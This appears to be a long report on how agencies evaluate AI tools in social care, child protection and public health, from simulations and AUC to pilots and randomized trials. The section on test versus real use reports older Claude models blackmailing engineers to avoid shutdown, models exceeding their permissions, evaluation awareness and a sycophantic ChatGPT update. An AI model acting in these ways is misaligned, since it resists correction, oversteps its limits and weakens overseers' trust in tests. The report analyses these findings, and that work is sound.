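A policy that calls women at random scores 0, and one trained on the person's own function scores 1. The Decision-Language Model averaged 0.93. The charity's old objective, which favours nobody, averaged 0.57, so a policy could score above 0.5 without using the instruction. Removing a step to test its effect is easy in a simulation. When the researchers removed the step in which the language model reviews the simulated results and tries again, the average fell to 0.87.

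A high score means agreement with one person's formula, which may not capture what health workers want. For an instruction about "technically challenged" women, the person who wrote the formula took the phrase to mean women who relied on a husband's or family member's phone. In one example, the language model first favoured women who were illiterate, used a husband's phone or took evening calls. After reviewing the simulated results, it narrowed this to women who used a husband's phone and had joined through certain organisations. Only about one in twenty of the features it chose for this instruction matched the formula. The policies still performed reasonably well, perhaps because the wrong features often occur together with the right ones.

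Many instructions contain two priorities that compete for the same calls. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that the Decision-Language Model sometimes chose a function that greatly helped one favoured group and harmed the other. Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, takes the final choice away from the language model. A separate component scores each candidate function on each priority, and the user decides whether to compare functions by the sum of their scores, the product, or the lowest score, which protects the group that would do worst. In simulations using the charity's data, the Social Choice Language Model raised the favoured groups' engagement by a combined 13 percent, compared with 7 percent for the Decision-Language Model.

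The researchers then asked both versions to avoid side effects on groups that the instruction did not mention. Adding this request to the older model's prompt eliminated the gain for the favoured groups and barely reduced the side effects. When the separate component also scored side effects, the side effects fell by about two-thirds and the gain remained. The language model dates from 2024, and current models may well follow a written request better. But an agency that relies on a sentence in a prompt to ensure fairness should at least run this kind of test.

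Part of the simulated benefit depends on probabilities that Verma and colleagues generated themselves, because the charity's records contained too few live calls to show reliably how much a call changes a woman's engagement. Their simulation can show who would get the calls, but not how many women would keep listening because of them. Researchers also decide how scarce the calls are. Verma and colleagues allowed 210 a week for 2,100 women, whereas *VORTEX* (2025), which tests another method of this kind, allowed 400 per round for 800 simulated women.

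Language models can also simulate clients. *What People Almost Did* (2026) distinguishes *behavioural fit* (simulated people act as real people did) from *representational adequacy* (they do so for the same reasons). One pregnant woman may miss an automated call because she shares the household phone, and another because she distrusts the caller. A simulation could reproduce the number of missed calls exactly but get the reasons wrong. It would then wrongly forecast the effect of a recording in a more trusted voice, which might win over the second woman but would not help the first.

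In some later studies, a language model also does the scoring. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combines an algorithm that chooses which health posts to upgrade with a language model that adjusts the plan to follow experts' written advice. The algorithm guarantees at least a share 1 − e^(−αβ) of the best possible population coverage, where α is the share of sites that must pass a coverage test and β is how close each of them must come to the best site available. The guarantee is 63 percent when both are 1, and 22 percent when both are 0.5, which leaves more room for the experts' advice. There is no such guarantee for agreement with the experts. The researchers measured it with scoring functions that a language model had written, which they call a "proxy for human evaluation".

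Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, used a language model as a judge to choose the better of two reward functions in 9,500 training examples, and later to help assess the model they had trained on those examples. They also compared the results with human-written functions, as Behari and colleagues had done, and on that measure performance improved when they deliberately corrupted some of the training labels. They suspect that the judge's labels were already unreliable, since judging a reward function requires working out which women would receive the calls.

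None of these papers reports using its method to allocate real calls. In *PRIORITY2REWARD*, Verma, Nguyen and colleagues built a dashboard where a health worker types a priority and sees which groups would gain, but they too demonstrated it on simulated data. ARMMAN has used call-allocation software in the field, but that software had a fixed objective and no language model.

### Accuracy on past records

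Developers of risk scores usually test them on old cases. They train the model on some of the records, use it to score the rest, and compare the scores with what happened. The most common summary is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the event occurred than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Suppose three of seven families became homeless again. There are 12 ways to pair one of them with one of the other four. If, in nine of those pairs, the model gives the higher score to the family that became homeless again, the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

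A model can have a good AUC and still raise many false alarms when the event is rare. For example, a child protection agency might receive 10,000 referrals, 200 of which concern children who will later suffer serious harm. A model with an AUC of about 0.83 might flag 70 percent of those 200 and 20 percent of the rest. It would then flag 140 children correctly and 1,960 wrongly, so only one flag in 15 would be right. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to a police visit.

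The figure also describes performance only in the place that supplied the records. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients. Agencies often buy tools that a vendor developed for another population, and Liu and colleagues warn that the vendor's figures may not predict performance in the new setting. A test on the agency's own records can reveal such a failure before anyone relies on the tool.

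### The outcomes that records lack

Past records show outcomes only for the decisions people made. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with bail. A judge wants to know whether a defendant would miss the trial if released, but the records cannot show this for defendants who were kept in jail. Banks have the same problem with applicants they turned down. Researchers who tested lending algorithms only on approved applicants got misleading estimates of the algorithms' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

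The gap can be dangerous in child protection. Suppose an agency has always given intensive support to families in which a parent is addicted to heroin, and most of those children have stayed safe. A model trained on the records will learn to associate heroin addiction with low risk. If the agency then uses the model to decide who gets support, it will withdraw support from the families who were benefiting from it. A test on old records would not reveal the mistake, because the families in the test data had support too.

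A model trained on older cases will overestimate defendants' risk if services have since improved, for example if courts now offer support that helps defendants avoid rearrest. The recorded outcome may also be a biased proxy for the real target. Rearrest, for instance, depends on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a finding holds for several imperfect measures and under different assumptions about how each relates to the real target.

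Even a perfect risk estimate does not identify who would benefit most from help. For example, one client might have a 60 percent chance of becoming homeless again without a flat and a 55 percent chance with one, while another client's chances are 40 and 10 percent. A risk model ranks the first client higher, although a flat would reduce the second client's risk by 30 percentage points and the first's by only 5. In potential-outcomes notation, the risk model ranks people by E[Y(0) | X], their expected outcome without help given their recorded characteristics X, while the benefit is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. An agency may still decide to house the first client because that client's need is greater. Liu and colleagues consider this legitimate if the agency is open about it.

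Statisticians can sometimes use old records to estimate how a new allocation rule would have performed, which they call *off-policy evaluation*. A common approach keeps the cases in which the old decision matches the new rule and gives more weight to those in which a match was unlikely. If a city housed one in four clients of a certain type, each housed client of that type counts as four. The calculation fails if the city never housed anyone of that type. Confounding can also bias the estimate if caseworkers chose whom to house for reasons they did not record.

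Evidence from education suggests that a model can predict accurately without benefiting the people it is meant to help. Wisconsin used a model to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study which found that this had weak or no effects on pupils' success, and that information about schools and districts could direct help as effectively as individual scores. Because the study was observational, some doubt remains about whether the model helped pupils, but a high AUC would not have resolved that doubt either.

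### Changing one detail of a case

Researchers can run software twice on the same case, changing a single detail, and observe both potential outcomes of the change. They can never observe both outcomes for a family that either gets a flat or does not.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied this idea to summaries of care records. Around a third of social workers use generative AI tools that can transcribe conversations, according to an estimate cited by Parker (2025) in *Transcribing trust*, and many of those tools also write summaries. Rickman took the records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped. Two leading open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, summarised both versions, as did two models from 2019, T5 and BART, which served as benchmarks. Local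 Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* gives the total as 29,616 pairs of summaries, which is 48 per person. Rickman compared the sentiment, wording and themes of the paired summaries.

Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any measure, T5 and BART showed some, and Gemma showed the largest. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Gemma's summaries of men were generally more negative and mentioned physical and mental health more often, while its summaries of women used more euphemisms and sometimes left out needs. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often for men. In one pair that Parker quotes, Mr Jones is "unable to access the community", whereas Mrs Jones, despite problems with mobility and memory, "is able to manage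 her daily activities".

This is strong evidence that Gemma treated identical needs differently, because only the gender had changed and the number of pairs was large. It does not show whether women would have received less care. A social worker who knows Mrs Jones may correct the summary, but a manager who reads only the summary may not. The test would also miss any bias already in the notes. If staff had recorded women's needs less fully, both versions of a woman's record would have the same gaps, and even Llama 3 would reproduce them.

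The result applies only to the versions Rickman tested. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* reports Google's response that Gemma was by then in its third generation. A newer version may be better, but Google's reply does not show that it is, and Llama 3's good result does not show that its successors will do as well. Rickman stressed that his research had found problems with one model while councils were deploying more all the time. A council can repeat the test on the exact product it plans to use, with its own instructions and notes, and again after each update.

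### From good test behaviour to good behaviour in use

Rickman's models performed the same task in the test as they would in a council office. Developers' alignment tests of general-purpose language models are often much less like the work an agency has in mind, so the agency needs to know how well good behaviour in those tests predicts good behaviour in that work.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied older versions of Anthropic's Claude that sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a news summary, Anthropic's usual alignment training consisted of chat conversations and did not cover models that act on their own through software tools. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like the test dilemmas, its test score improved but its behaviour in separate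 audits did not. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a very different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

Alignment training can generalize to situations very different from the training cases, but a developer cannot assume that it will. An agency therefore has reason to keep some test cases secret from its vendor. If the vendor has trained on similar cases, a good score may reflect little more than that training.

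A system that makes no errors in testing can still make them in deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. But if a system makes no errors in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 300 tests without an error, the rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. In a programme like Maryland's, with more than 150,000 documents a month, that would mean about 1,500 errors a month.

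This calculation assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, and a language model may not. Developers use the term *evaluation awareness* for signs that a model recognises it is being tested, such as mentioning the possibility in its written reasoning. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by the news site Transformer. OpenAI similarly cautions in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and advises readers to weigh the results together with the remaining failures, the signs of evaluation awareness and the limits of its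 monitoring.

The tests therefore cannot rule out that the models behave worse when they take a situation to be real, although this evidence does not prove that they do. This problem does not affect a simple risk score, which always gives the same result for the same input. For a language model, an agency can make tests harder to recognise by using real case files, with proper privacy protection, instead of invented clients with tidy problems. It can also run the model on incoming cases without showing staff the output, as Amsterdam did in its first test of Smart Check.

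Pre-deployment tests miss some faults because nobody thought to check for them. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users excessively and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the fault came to light only when users reported it, according to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. A benefits assistant with the same fault might agree with every claimant who believed they were eligible.

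### What these tests can settle

Tests before deployment can refute or partly support claims about aims, rules and fairness. They provide little evidence about oversight and stability. They cannot establish that clients will be better off, because testers have to assume what effect the help will have.

| Claim | A result that would count against it | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The system takes help away from a group it should favour | It follows the instruction as the testers understood it, in the conditions they simulated |
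| Rules | A serious breach, where the rule allows none | Breaches are rare in cases like those tested, if the system behaves the same way in use |
| Fairness | Summaries understate the same needs when the client is a woman | Equal treatment on the chosen measure, for the groups and version tested |
| Oversight | Staff have no practical way to change the output | Correction is possible; whether staff will do it remains unknown |
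| Outcome | The tool ranks cases no better than chance, so it is unlikely to help | A forecast that depends on the assumed effect of the help |
| Stability | Accuracy drops sharply on the most recent year's records | The system coped with past changes |

An agency can learn a little about how well oversight works by giving caseworkers old cases with errors planted in the tool's advice. If they miss most of the errors in a quiet room, they are unlikely to catch them with a full caseload. A high detection rate is less informative, because caseworkers also behave differently when they know they are being tested.

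## Pilots, interviews and before-and-after comparisons

Many agencies adopt an AI tool after a pilot in which some of their staff use it on live cases for a few months. A pilot involves real clients and deadlines, which a test on old records cannot reproduce. But it usually has no comparison group, so the agency can only compare the results with what staff did before, or what they remember doing.

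### The English pilots

The Swindon pilot that ministers cited in November 2026 took place between April and July 2024. According to Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024), 19 social workers and one support officer used Magic Notes, a tool that records a conversation with a client and drafts the assessment from it. They used it in 184 meetings, about nine each. The average Care Act conversation, in which a social worker finds out what help an adult needs, went from 90 minutes to 35, although the Department of Health and Social Care gives the new figure as 30. Writing up an assessment went from four hours to one and a half, and administrative time fell by 63 percent.

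The 63 percent figure probably restates the write-up result, since a fall from 4 hours to 1.5 is 62.5 percent. If so, it depends on whether write-ups used to average four hours. The council says they did, but the vendor's account, Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers*, says they took "up to" four hours. If the average was three hours, the reduction would be only 50 percent.

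Beam also calls the evaluation independent. Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care*, a case study from an association of public-sector IT professionals, says the council produced the evaluation, using baseline studies of staff time and surveys of practitioners. The council was independent of the vendor, but it had chosen the tool and later signed a new six-month contract for it. None of the three accounts mentions staff who worked without the tool over the same months, or explains how staff chose the 184 meetings. If they picked simpler cases, the write-ups would have been shorter even without the tool.

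Even so, Magic Notes very likely saved these staff time. A saving of two and a half hours per assessment is hard to explain away, and every practitioner in the pilot wanted to keep the tool. There is much less evidence about residents. The accounts give no figures on the accuracy of the assessments, the care that people received afterwards, or what residents thought of the recording. Conversations were shorter, but this may be because social workers who no longer stopped to take notes covered the same ground faster, or because clients had less chance to talk. The council could have checked by asking clients, or by comparing the needs that social workers identified with and without the tool.

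Peterborough's Hey Geraldine answers staff questions about sensors, apps and other devices that help people live at home. Apolitical's *Hey Geraldine* reports that practitioners often had to ask one very experienced colleague before the council built the tool, and describes the results as "early testing". The published figures are more than 1,200 questions and about 15 minutes saved on each, or roughly 300 hours in total. The government's announcement does not explain how anyone measured the 15 minutes, or what staff would otherwise have done, such as waiting for that colleague, searching the web or managing without an answer.

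The number of questions is evidence that staff used the assistant, but not that its answers were right. A wrong answer could also save 15 minutes. The council's leader, Dennis Jones, gave the example of a worker asking how to help someone who forgets to turn the oven off. The assistant might suggest a locking cooker valve. To find out whether such advice helps, the council would need to know whether the person got a valve and whether it prevented any accidents. Jones also wrote that the assistant, "along with other measures", had helped people regain their independence. That may be true, but his statement is not enough to tell how much the assistant contributed.

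Other councils have run similar pilots. Practitioners in Somerset Council's 20-person trial of Magic Notes reported saving around 11 hours a week, and the council then began a wider rollout. Stephen Morgan, chief social work officer in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, described the rollout there in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* and reported average savings of up to nine hours a week in the first team to use the tool. The council trained 1,100 staff but left use voluntary, and about 300 now use the tool regularly. If each regular user saved nine hours a week and everyone else saved nothing, the average across all trained staff, the intention-to-treat effect, would be about two and a half hours a week.

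### Interviews about AI note-taking

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of these tools, in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools, and also spoke to managers and outside experts. The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland.

In interviews, some social workers said the tools had halved the time they spent producing documents, and a few were working normal hours for the first time in years. Others saved two or three minutes at a time, and some saved nothing because they checked every line of the draft.

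Several had also found false statements. In one case the tool had recorded symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned. The social worker caught the error before the record went into the council's system. Other drafts contained wrong names, or remarks about pets and the weather in place of a child's distress at their parents' arguments. One social worker called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

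The councils' own evaluations would rarely have picked this up. They mostly measured hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and waiting lists, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises people on care law. A few better-funded councils also involved people with experience of care. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, blames a shortage of resources, which pushes councils towards quick, light pilots and sometimes a shortened procurement process.

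Interviews are good for finding problems that nobody had thought to measure. A single well-described case is enough to show that a tool can wrongly describe a client as suicidal, and an agency that had assumed otherwise should change its procedures. Interviews can also reveal differences that an average hides. Some social workers checked a draft by skimming it for two minutes, while others spent an hour, and an agency that says its staff correct the tool's drafts is describing both groups.

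Interviews cannot show how often AI errors happen. Imagine 30 social workers have each used a tool for 100 records, and one of them reports an invented passage. The rate looks like 1 in 3,000, but if social workers notice only one such passage in ten, the true rate is nearer 1 in 300. The people who agree to an interview may also be unusually keen on the tool or worried about it. In the institute's study, nobody thought errors had slipped through in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records.

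To measure one, a council would need to compare a random sample of records with the recordings. It would also need a sample of records social workers wrote without AI, because tired people make mistakes too. Parker accepts that a responsibly used tool might produce records at least as good as a stretched social worker's own notes. She also points out that a slight but persistent gender bias is harder for a social worker to spot than a false statement. Interviews with users would probably miss such a bias, which Rickman found by testing paired summaries.

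There is even less evidence on what clients think. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, call public perspectives "heavily underexplored". At the CELCIS webinar, Jed Meers described an experiment in which English carers read one of three randomly assigned versions of a care assessment. The social worker took notes by hand, checked a summary written by an AI tool, or used an AI summary with no mention of a check. Ratings dropped sharply on almost every measure when no check was mentioned. Carers rated the process with a checked summary as more transparent than note-taking by hand, but worse for privacy and for treating the client as a person. The experiment measured reactions to a story, not a real assessment, but people's approval seems to depend on the check, which some social workers finish in two minutes.

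### Amsterdam's decision to stop

Amsterdam measured bias and the number of investigations, as well as time, in its pilot of Smart Check. The city dropped the model after investigations increased instead of falling and a new bias, against women and Dutch nationals, replaced the old one.

Before Smart Check became routine, the pilot exposed a failure that the test without consequences for applicants had missed. This was possible because the city recorded the results it cared about, including wrong flags for each group, and was prepared to abandon a project it had spent years on. Swindon's published measures were time and staff opinion, which could have shown little against the tool except that it saved no time or that staff disliked it.

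Amsterdam also had no comparison group, so it could not establish why the model had failed. It still had good reason to switch the model off, whatever the cause, because it wanted fewer investigations and got more. A claim of success would have needed stronger evidence, because investigations could have fallen for reasons unrelated to the model. The lack of a comparison may also have led the city to abandon a model that a simple correction would have improved, if the main problem was the low cut-off.

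### Comparing before and after

A *before-and-after comparison* subtracts the average outcome before an agency introduced a tool from the average afterwards. It therefore attributes the effects of anything else that changed to the tool. In an example from Liu and colleagues, New Jersey began using an algorithmic risk assessment in bail decisions in 2017, and the number of people in jail awaiting trial has since fallen by 67 percent. But jurisdictions often introduce risk scores alongside wider reforms of prosecution and bail, so it is hard to tell how much of such a fall the scores caused.

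An improvement that began before a tool was introduced can look like a benefit of the tool. In this invented example, a housing agency introduces a matching tool after the fourth half-year, and a neighbouring agency never uses one. The figures show the percentage of clients who still have a home a year after moving in.

| Half-year | Agency with the tool | Neighbour without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 |
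| 2 | 62 | 57 |
| 3 | 64 | 59 |
| 4 | 66 | 61 |
| 5 (tool in use) | 68 | 63 |
| 6 (tool in use) | 70 | 65 |
| 7 (tool in use) | 72 | 67 |
| 8 (tool in use) | 74 | 69 |

The tool had no effect, although the agency could truthfully announce that its average improved from 63 percent to 71 percent. The average was already rising by two points every half-year, perhaps because rents were falling, and it kept rising at the same rate.

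An *interrupted time series* avoids this mistake by using the trend. Researchers fit a line to the results from before the change, extend it, and compare the later results with it:

outcome = a + b × time + c × after + d × (time since the change) × after

"After" is 0 before the tool is in use and 1 once it is. The coefficient b is the old trend, c is any sudden jump, and d is any change in the slope. In the example, b is 2 and both c and d are 0. If the tool had kept three more people in every hundred housed, the last four figures would have been 71, 73, 75 and 77, and c would have been 3, whereas the before-and-after comparison would have given 11.

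The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the tool. It needs enough earlier measurements to establish that trend, and it cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the same month.

A *difference-in-differences* design uses a group that did not get the tool:

effect = (change where the tool was used) − (change where it was not)

The neighbouring agency also improved by eight points, from 58 to 66 percent, so the estimated effect is 8 − 8 = 0. The two agencies can start at different levels, but the design assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which researchers call *parallel trends*. Researchers can check whether the agencies moved together before the tool was introduced, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. If the first agency also hired ten new caseworkers when it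 bought the tool, the estimate would include the effect of their work.

The choice of site can also make a tool look more helpful than it is. Morgan chose his first team in Dumfries and Galloway partly because it had many vacancies and he wanted an immediate impact. That is a sensible way to direct help, but a team in an unusually bad period often recovers somewhat without any, a pattern known as *regression to the mean*. In a before-and-after comparison, that recovery would look like an effect of the tool.

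### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score in child protection since August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, the tool estimates the risk that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. The call screener, who decides whether the county should investigate, sees a score from 1 to 20. At the highest scores the software makes investigation the default, but a supervisor can override that default. The investigators who visit the family never see the score. More serious allegations of abuse always lead to an investigation, so the tool does not affect those cases.

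The county hired outside researchers to evaluate the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) applied interrupted time series analysis to about 31,000 children from before the change and 34,000 from after it. The share of children the county investigated had been falling before the change and stopped falling after it. Investigations also became better targeted, in that more of them led to further action or to another report within 60 days. Part of this gain faded over time, and it faded faster for Black children. Screeners did not become noticeably more consistent with one another, but only 11 of them had handled enough cases in both periods to be compared, so the study could easily have missed an improvement.

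Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince attribute these results to the tool "and associated policies", because the county changed its rule on home visits at the same time. Staff previously had to visit any home with a child under seven before they could dismiss a report. The county lowered that age to four and added other conditions, such as home schooling. The rule affected which families the county investigated, so a time series cannot separate its effect from the tool's.

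Most of the public argument has been about race. In its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that the gap between Black and White children in opened cases had narrowed because it had opened cases for more White children. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group, agreed that the gap had narrowed but objected to how. The change was good if an opened case mainly brings a family help, which White children had been missing. If it mainly brings surveillance and a risk of losing the child, the county narrowed the gap by burdening more families.

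The most thorough study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, July 2026), examined nearly 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. That gap fell by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest among the highest-risk reports, where investigation had become the default, and there it lasted. Across all reports, the gap dropped sharply in the year the county introduced the tool and then partly returned.

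Rittenhouse and colleagues used difference-in-differences to study removals from home, with abuse reports, which the tool did not affect, as the comparison group. They estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, about half its earlier size. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to no change, so the evidence for this effect is moderate. They could not use the same method for investigations because the county investigates every abuse report, so the racial gap in investigations of those reports is always zero.

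Earlier estimates for removals were larger. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), a second evaluation that the county commissioned, found "suggestive evidence" that the gap had disappeared. A 2023 draft of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues put the reduction at 73 percent, though it counted only reports that the county had investigated. All these estimates point in the same direction, but their range is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

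The second evaluation found that the county was opening 20 percent fewer cases after neglect reports, a fall that could have been mistaken for an effect of the tool. But in an April 2024 research review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services noted a similar relative fall in cases opened after abuse reports, which the tool could not have caused. The fall in neglect cases may therefore have had little to do with the tool.

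Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the tool's introduction did not coincide with other changes to screening or investigation. That is hard to reconcile with the home-visit rule that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe. The rule would bias the estimates only if it affected Black and White children differently, which is possible. Using abuse reports as a comparison would not remove such a bias, since staff could never dismiss those reports. Two of the Rittenhouse paper's three authors disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. This makes studies by people with no stake in the result more valuable, though it does not make the paper's analysis wrong.

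They also argue that the tool made both Black and White children better off. The share of neglect reports that screeners dismissed but that were followed by a removal within six months fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for White children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children. Investigations that did not lead to a removal became slightly less common for both groups overall, but more common among the highest-risk reports. If these figures reflect children's safety, the county was missing fewer children in serious danger while investigating fewer families unnecessarily.

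The finding about dismissed reports is weaker evidence than the result on racial gaps. It is a simple before-and-after comparison, because the county never dismisses abuse reports and so they can't serve as a control group. The study also uses the child protection system's own decisions to judge whether children were better off. It counts a removal as a sign that a child was in danger, but the removal may have been a mistake, and the study has no data on children's injuries, health or schooling. The finding is encouraging, but showing that children were better off requires measures that the agency does not decide. A randomized trial of a similar score in Colorado used hospital visits for injuries.

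Critics have raised objections that these studies only partly address. HRDAG, a group that analyses human rights data, emphasises in *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) that a wrong flag can put a child in foster care and leave the parents with a long fight to get the child back. An Associated Press investigation questioned the tool's reliability and warned that it could harden racial disparities. The county has published replies to several critics. For example, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page about the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, accuses the author Virginia Eubanks of "numerous inaccuracies".

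Part of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. In 2022 Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with the decisions the score alone would have produced, and concluded that the workers reduced the algorithm's racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers who have the score with workers who did not, and conclude that the algorithm reduced the workers' disparities. Both conclusions can be true. The second comparison is more relevant to a county deciding whether to give its screeners a score, and the first gives a reason not to let the score decide alone.

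A technical fault in the tool's first year provided some evidence on oversight. It gave screeners wrong scores for some families, but their decisions followed the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong ones on the screen. This resembles a test with planted errors, except that the screeners did not know about it and the families were real. The county cites it as proof that staff do not follow the tool blindly, but most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the fault provides little evidence about how staff would respond to a serious error. The county's review also reports that some screeners felt pressure to follow the score and did not know how the tool calculated it.

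In discussion groups, 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others were mostly negative about such models. Some wanted the money to go to families instead, and some saw the tools as an extension of surveillance. The county replied that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps and that their concerns did not appear justified. That evidence is relevant to the fear that the tool would make racial disparities worse, but not to whether the county should spend its money on prediction at all.

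### The Wisconsin dropout warning system

Wisconsin's system scores pupils by their risk of dropping out and sorts them into risk categories. A before-and-after comparison of graduation rates would be unconvincing, because many other things about schools change over the years. Comparing flagged pupils with unflagged ones would be worse, because the model flags pupils who are likely to do badly, so even a very helpful system would appear to do harm.

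The cut-offs between categories allow a fairer comparison. Pupils just above and just below a cut-off are otherwise very similar, but only those above it get a warning. If the warnings lead schools to give useful help, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off. The observational study of Wisconsin that Liu and colleagues cite used this design, called *regression discontinuity*. It found weak or no effects, so the warnings apparently did little for pupils near the cut-offs. They may have done more for pupils at much higher risk, whom this design cannot assess. Rittenhouse and colleagues are now studying investigations in Allegheny at the score where the high-risk default begins.

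Predictions may still be useful in education despite this result. Liu and colleagues also describe a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, in which data-guided advice to students raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The university both identified students who might need advice and gave it to them, whereas a warning in Wisconsin could help a pupil only if the school acted on it and had something to offer.

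## Randomized trials of decision aids in child protection

Researchers in two Colorado counties randomized when child protection workers could see a risk score, which nobody did in Allegheny. In one county, children whose cases workers discussed with a score later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds that can indicate abuse or neglect. In the other, Douglas County, a closely related score seems to have changed few decisions.

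### The score and the team that sees it

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the trial in the first county, one of the largest in Colorado. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a New Zealand research group that had worked on similar tools for Allegheny and Douglas County, built the score. It runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. At most about 0.5 percent of children with a score of 1 enter foster care in that time, compared with 14 percent at a score of 15 and 48 percent at 20.

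The developers trained the model on about 500,000 child referrals from 2010 to 2014, and its AUC is 0.76. It uses several hundred facts about the household, and most of its predictive power comes from past contact with child protection. It leaves out race and the allegation in the current call. A child with no such past contact may therefore get a very low score even when the caller alleges sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate.

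A team of about six workers meets each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. Someone reads the caller's account aloud, and then the supervisor usually looks up the scores. The screen shows each child's score and highlights the highest in the household. The team discusses the referral until it agrees, and sends an investigator in about 30 percent of cases. The investigators do not get the score. Workers could already look up nearly all the information behind it, so the score mainly adds a one-number summary of a long family history.

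### How the trial assigned families

For 17 months from November 2020, software randomly assigned each household, at its first referral, to have its scores shown or hidden. The household kept that assignment if it was referred again, and the average child had more than two referrals during the trial. The trial therefore compared showing the scores at every referral with never showing them.

The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. Teams wrote down a score in at least 73 percent of the discussions where they could see one. All the main results are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the children whose scores nobody looked up.

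Software faults disrupted the random assignment of some children. Until March 2021, the developers' software overwrote some households' assignments, and Grimon and Mills dropped the 238 children affected. The developers' attempted repair caused two more problems. When a household came to include children from both groups, the software moved all of them to the group with the tool, which affected 80 children in the analysis. It also began to assign children without a recorded mother one at a time. Because mixed households were moved to the tool group, three such siblings would stay in the control group only if all three were assigned to it, which had a 1 in 8 chance instead of 1 in 2.

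Large sibling groups therefore got the tool too often, and a simple comparison would have mixed up the effect of the tool with the effect of family size. Grimon and Mills corrected for this by comparing children from sibling groups of the same size, among whom assignment was still random. This works well for the 843 children concerned, but Grimon and Mills have no equally good correction for the 80 who switched. If the analysis assigns all 80 the lowest possible level of harm, the main result shrinks by about a fifth and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.101). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

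### Hospital visits

The Allegheny studies had to measure children's safety by the agency's own decisions. Grimon and Mills instead matched the children to statewide hospital records. They combined six counts into a harm index: urgent visits, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or other substances, diagnosed maltreatment, and deliberate injuries. They began counting 30 days after the referral so that the index would not count medical checks arranged by an investigator as harm.

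The researchers registered a plan before the analysis and list their departures from it. The table gives the main results from the February 2026 version of the paper. The standard deviation measures how widely children differ on the index.

| Result with the tool | Estimate | Planned in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits for injury | 21 percent fewer (p = 0.068) | Yes |
| Harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046) | The plan named hospital outcomes, but not how to combine them |
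| Children in the worst 1 percent of the index | About two-thirds fewer | No |
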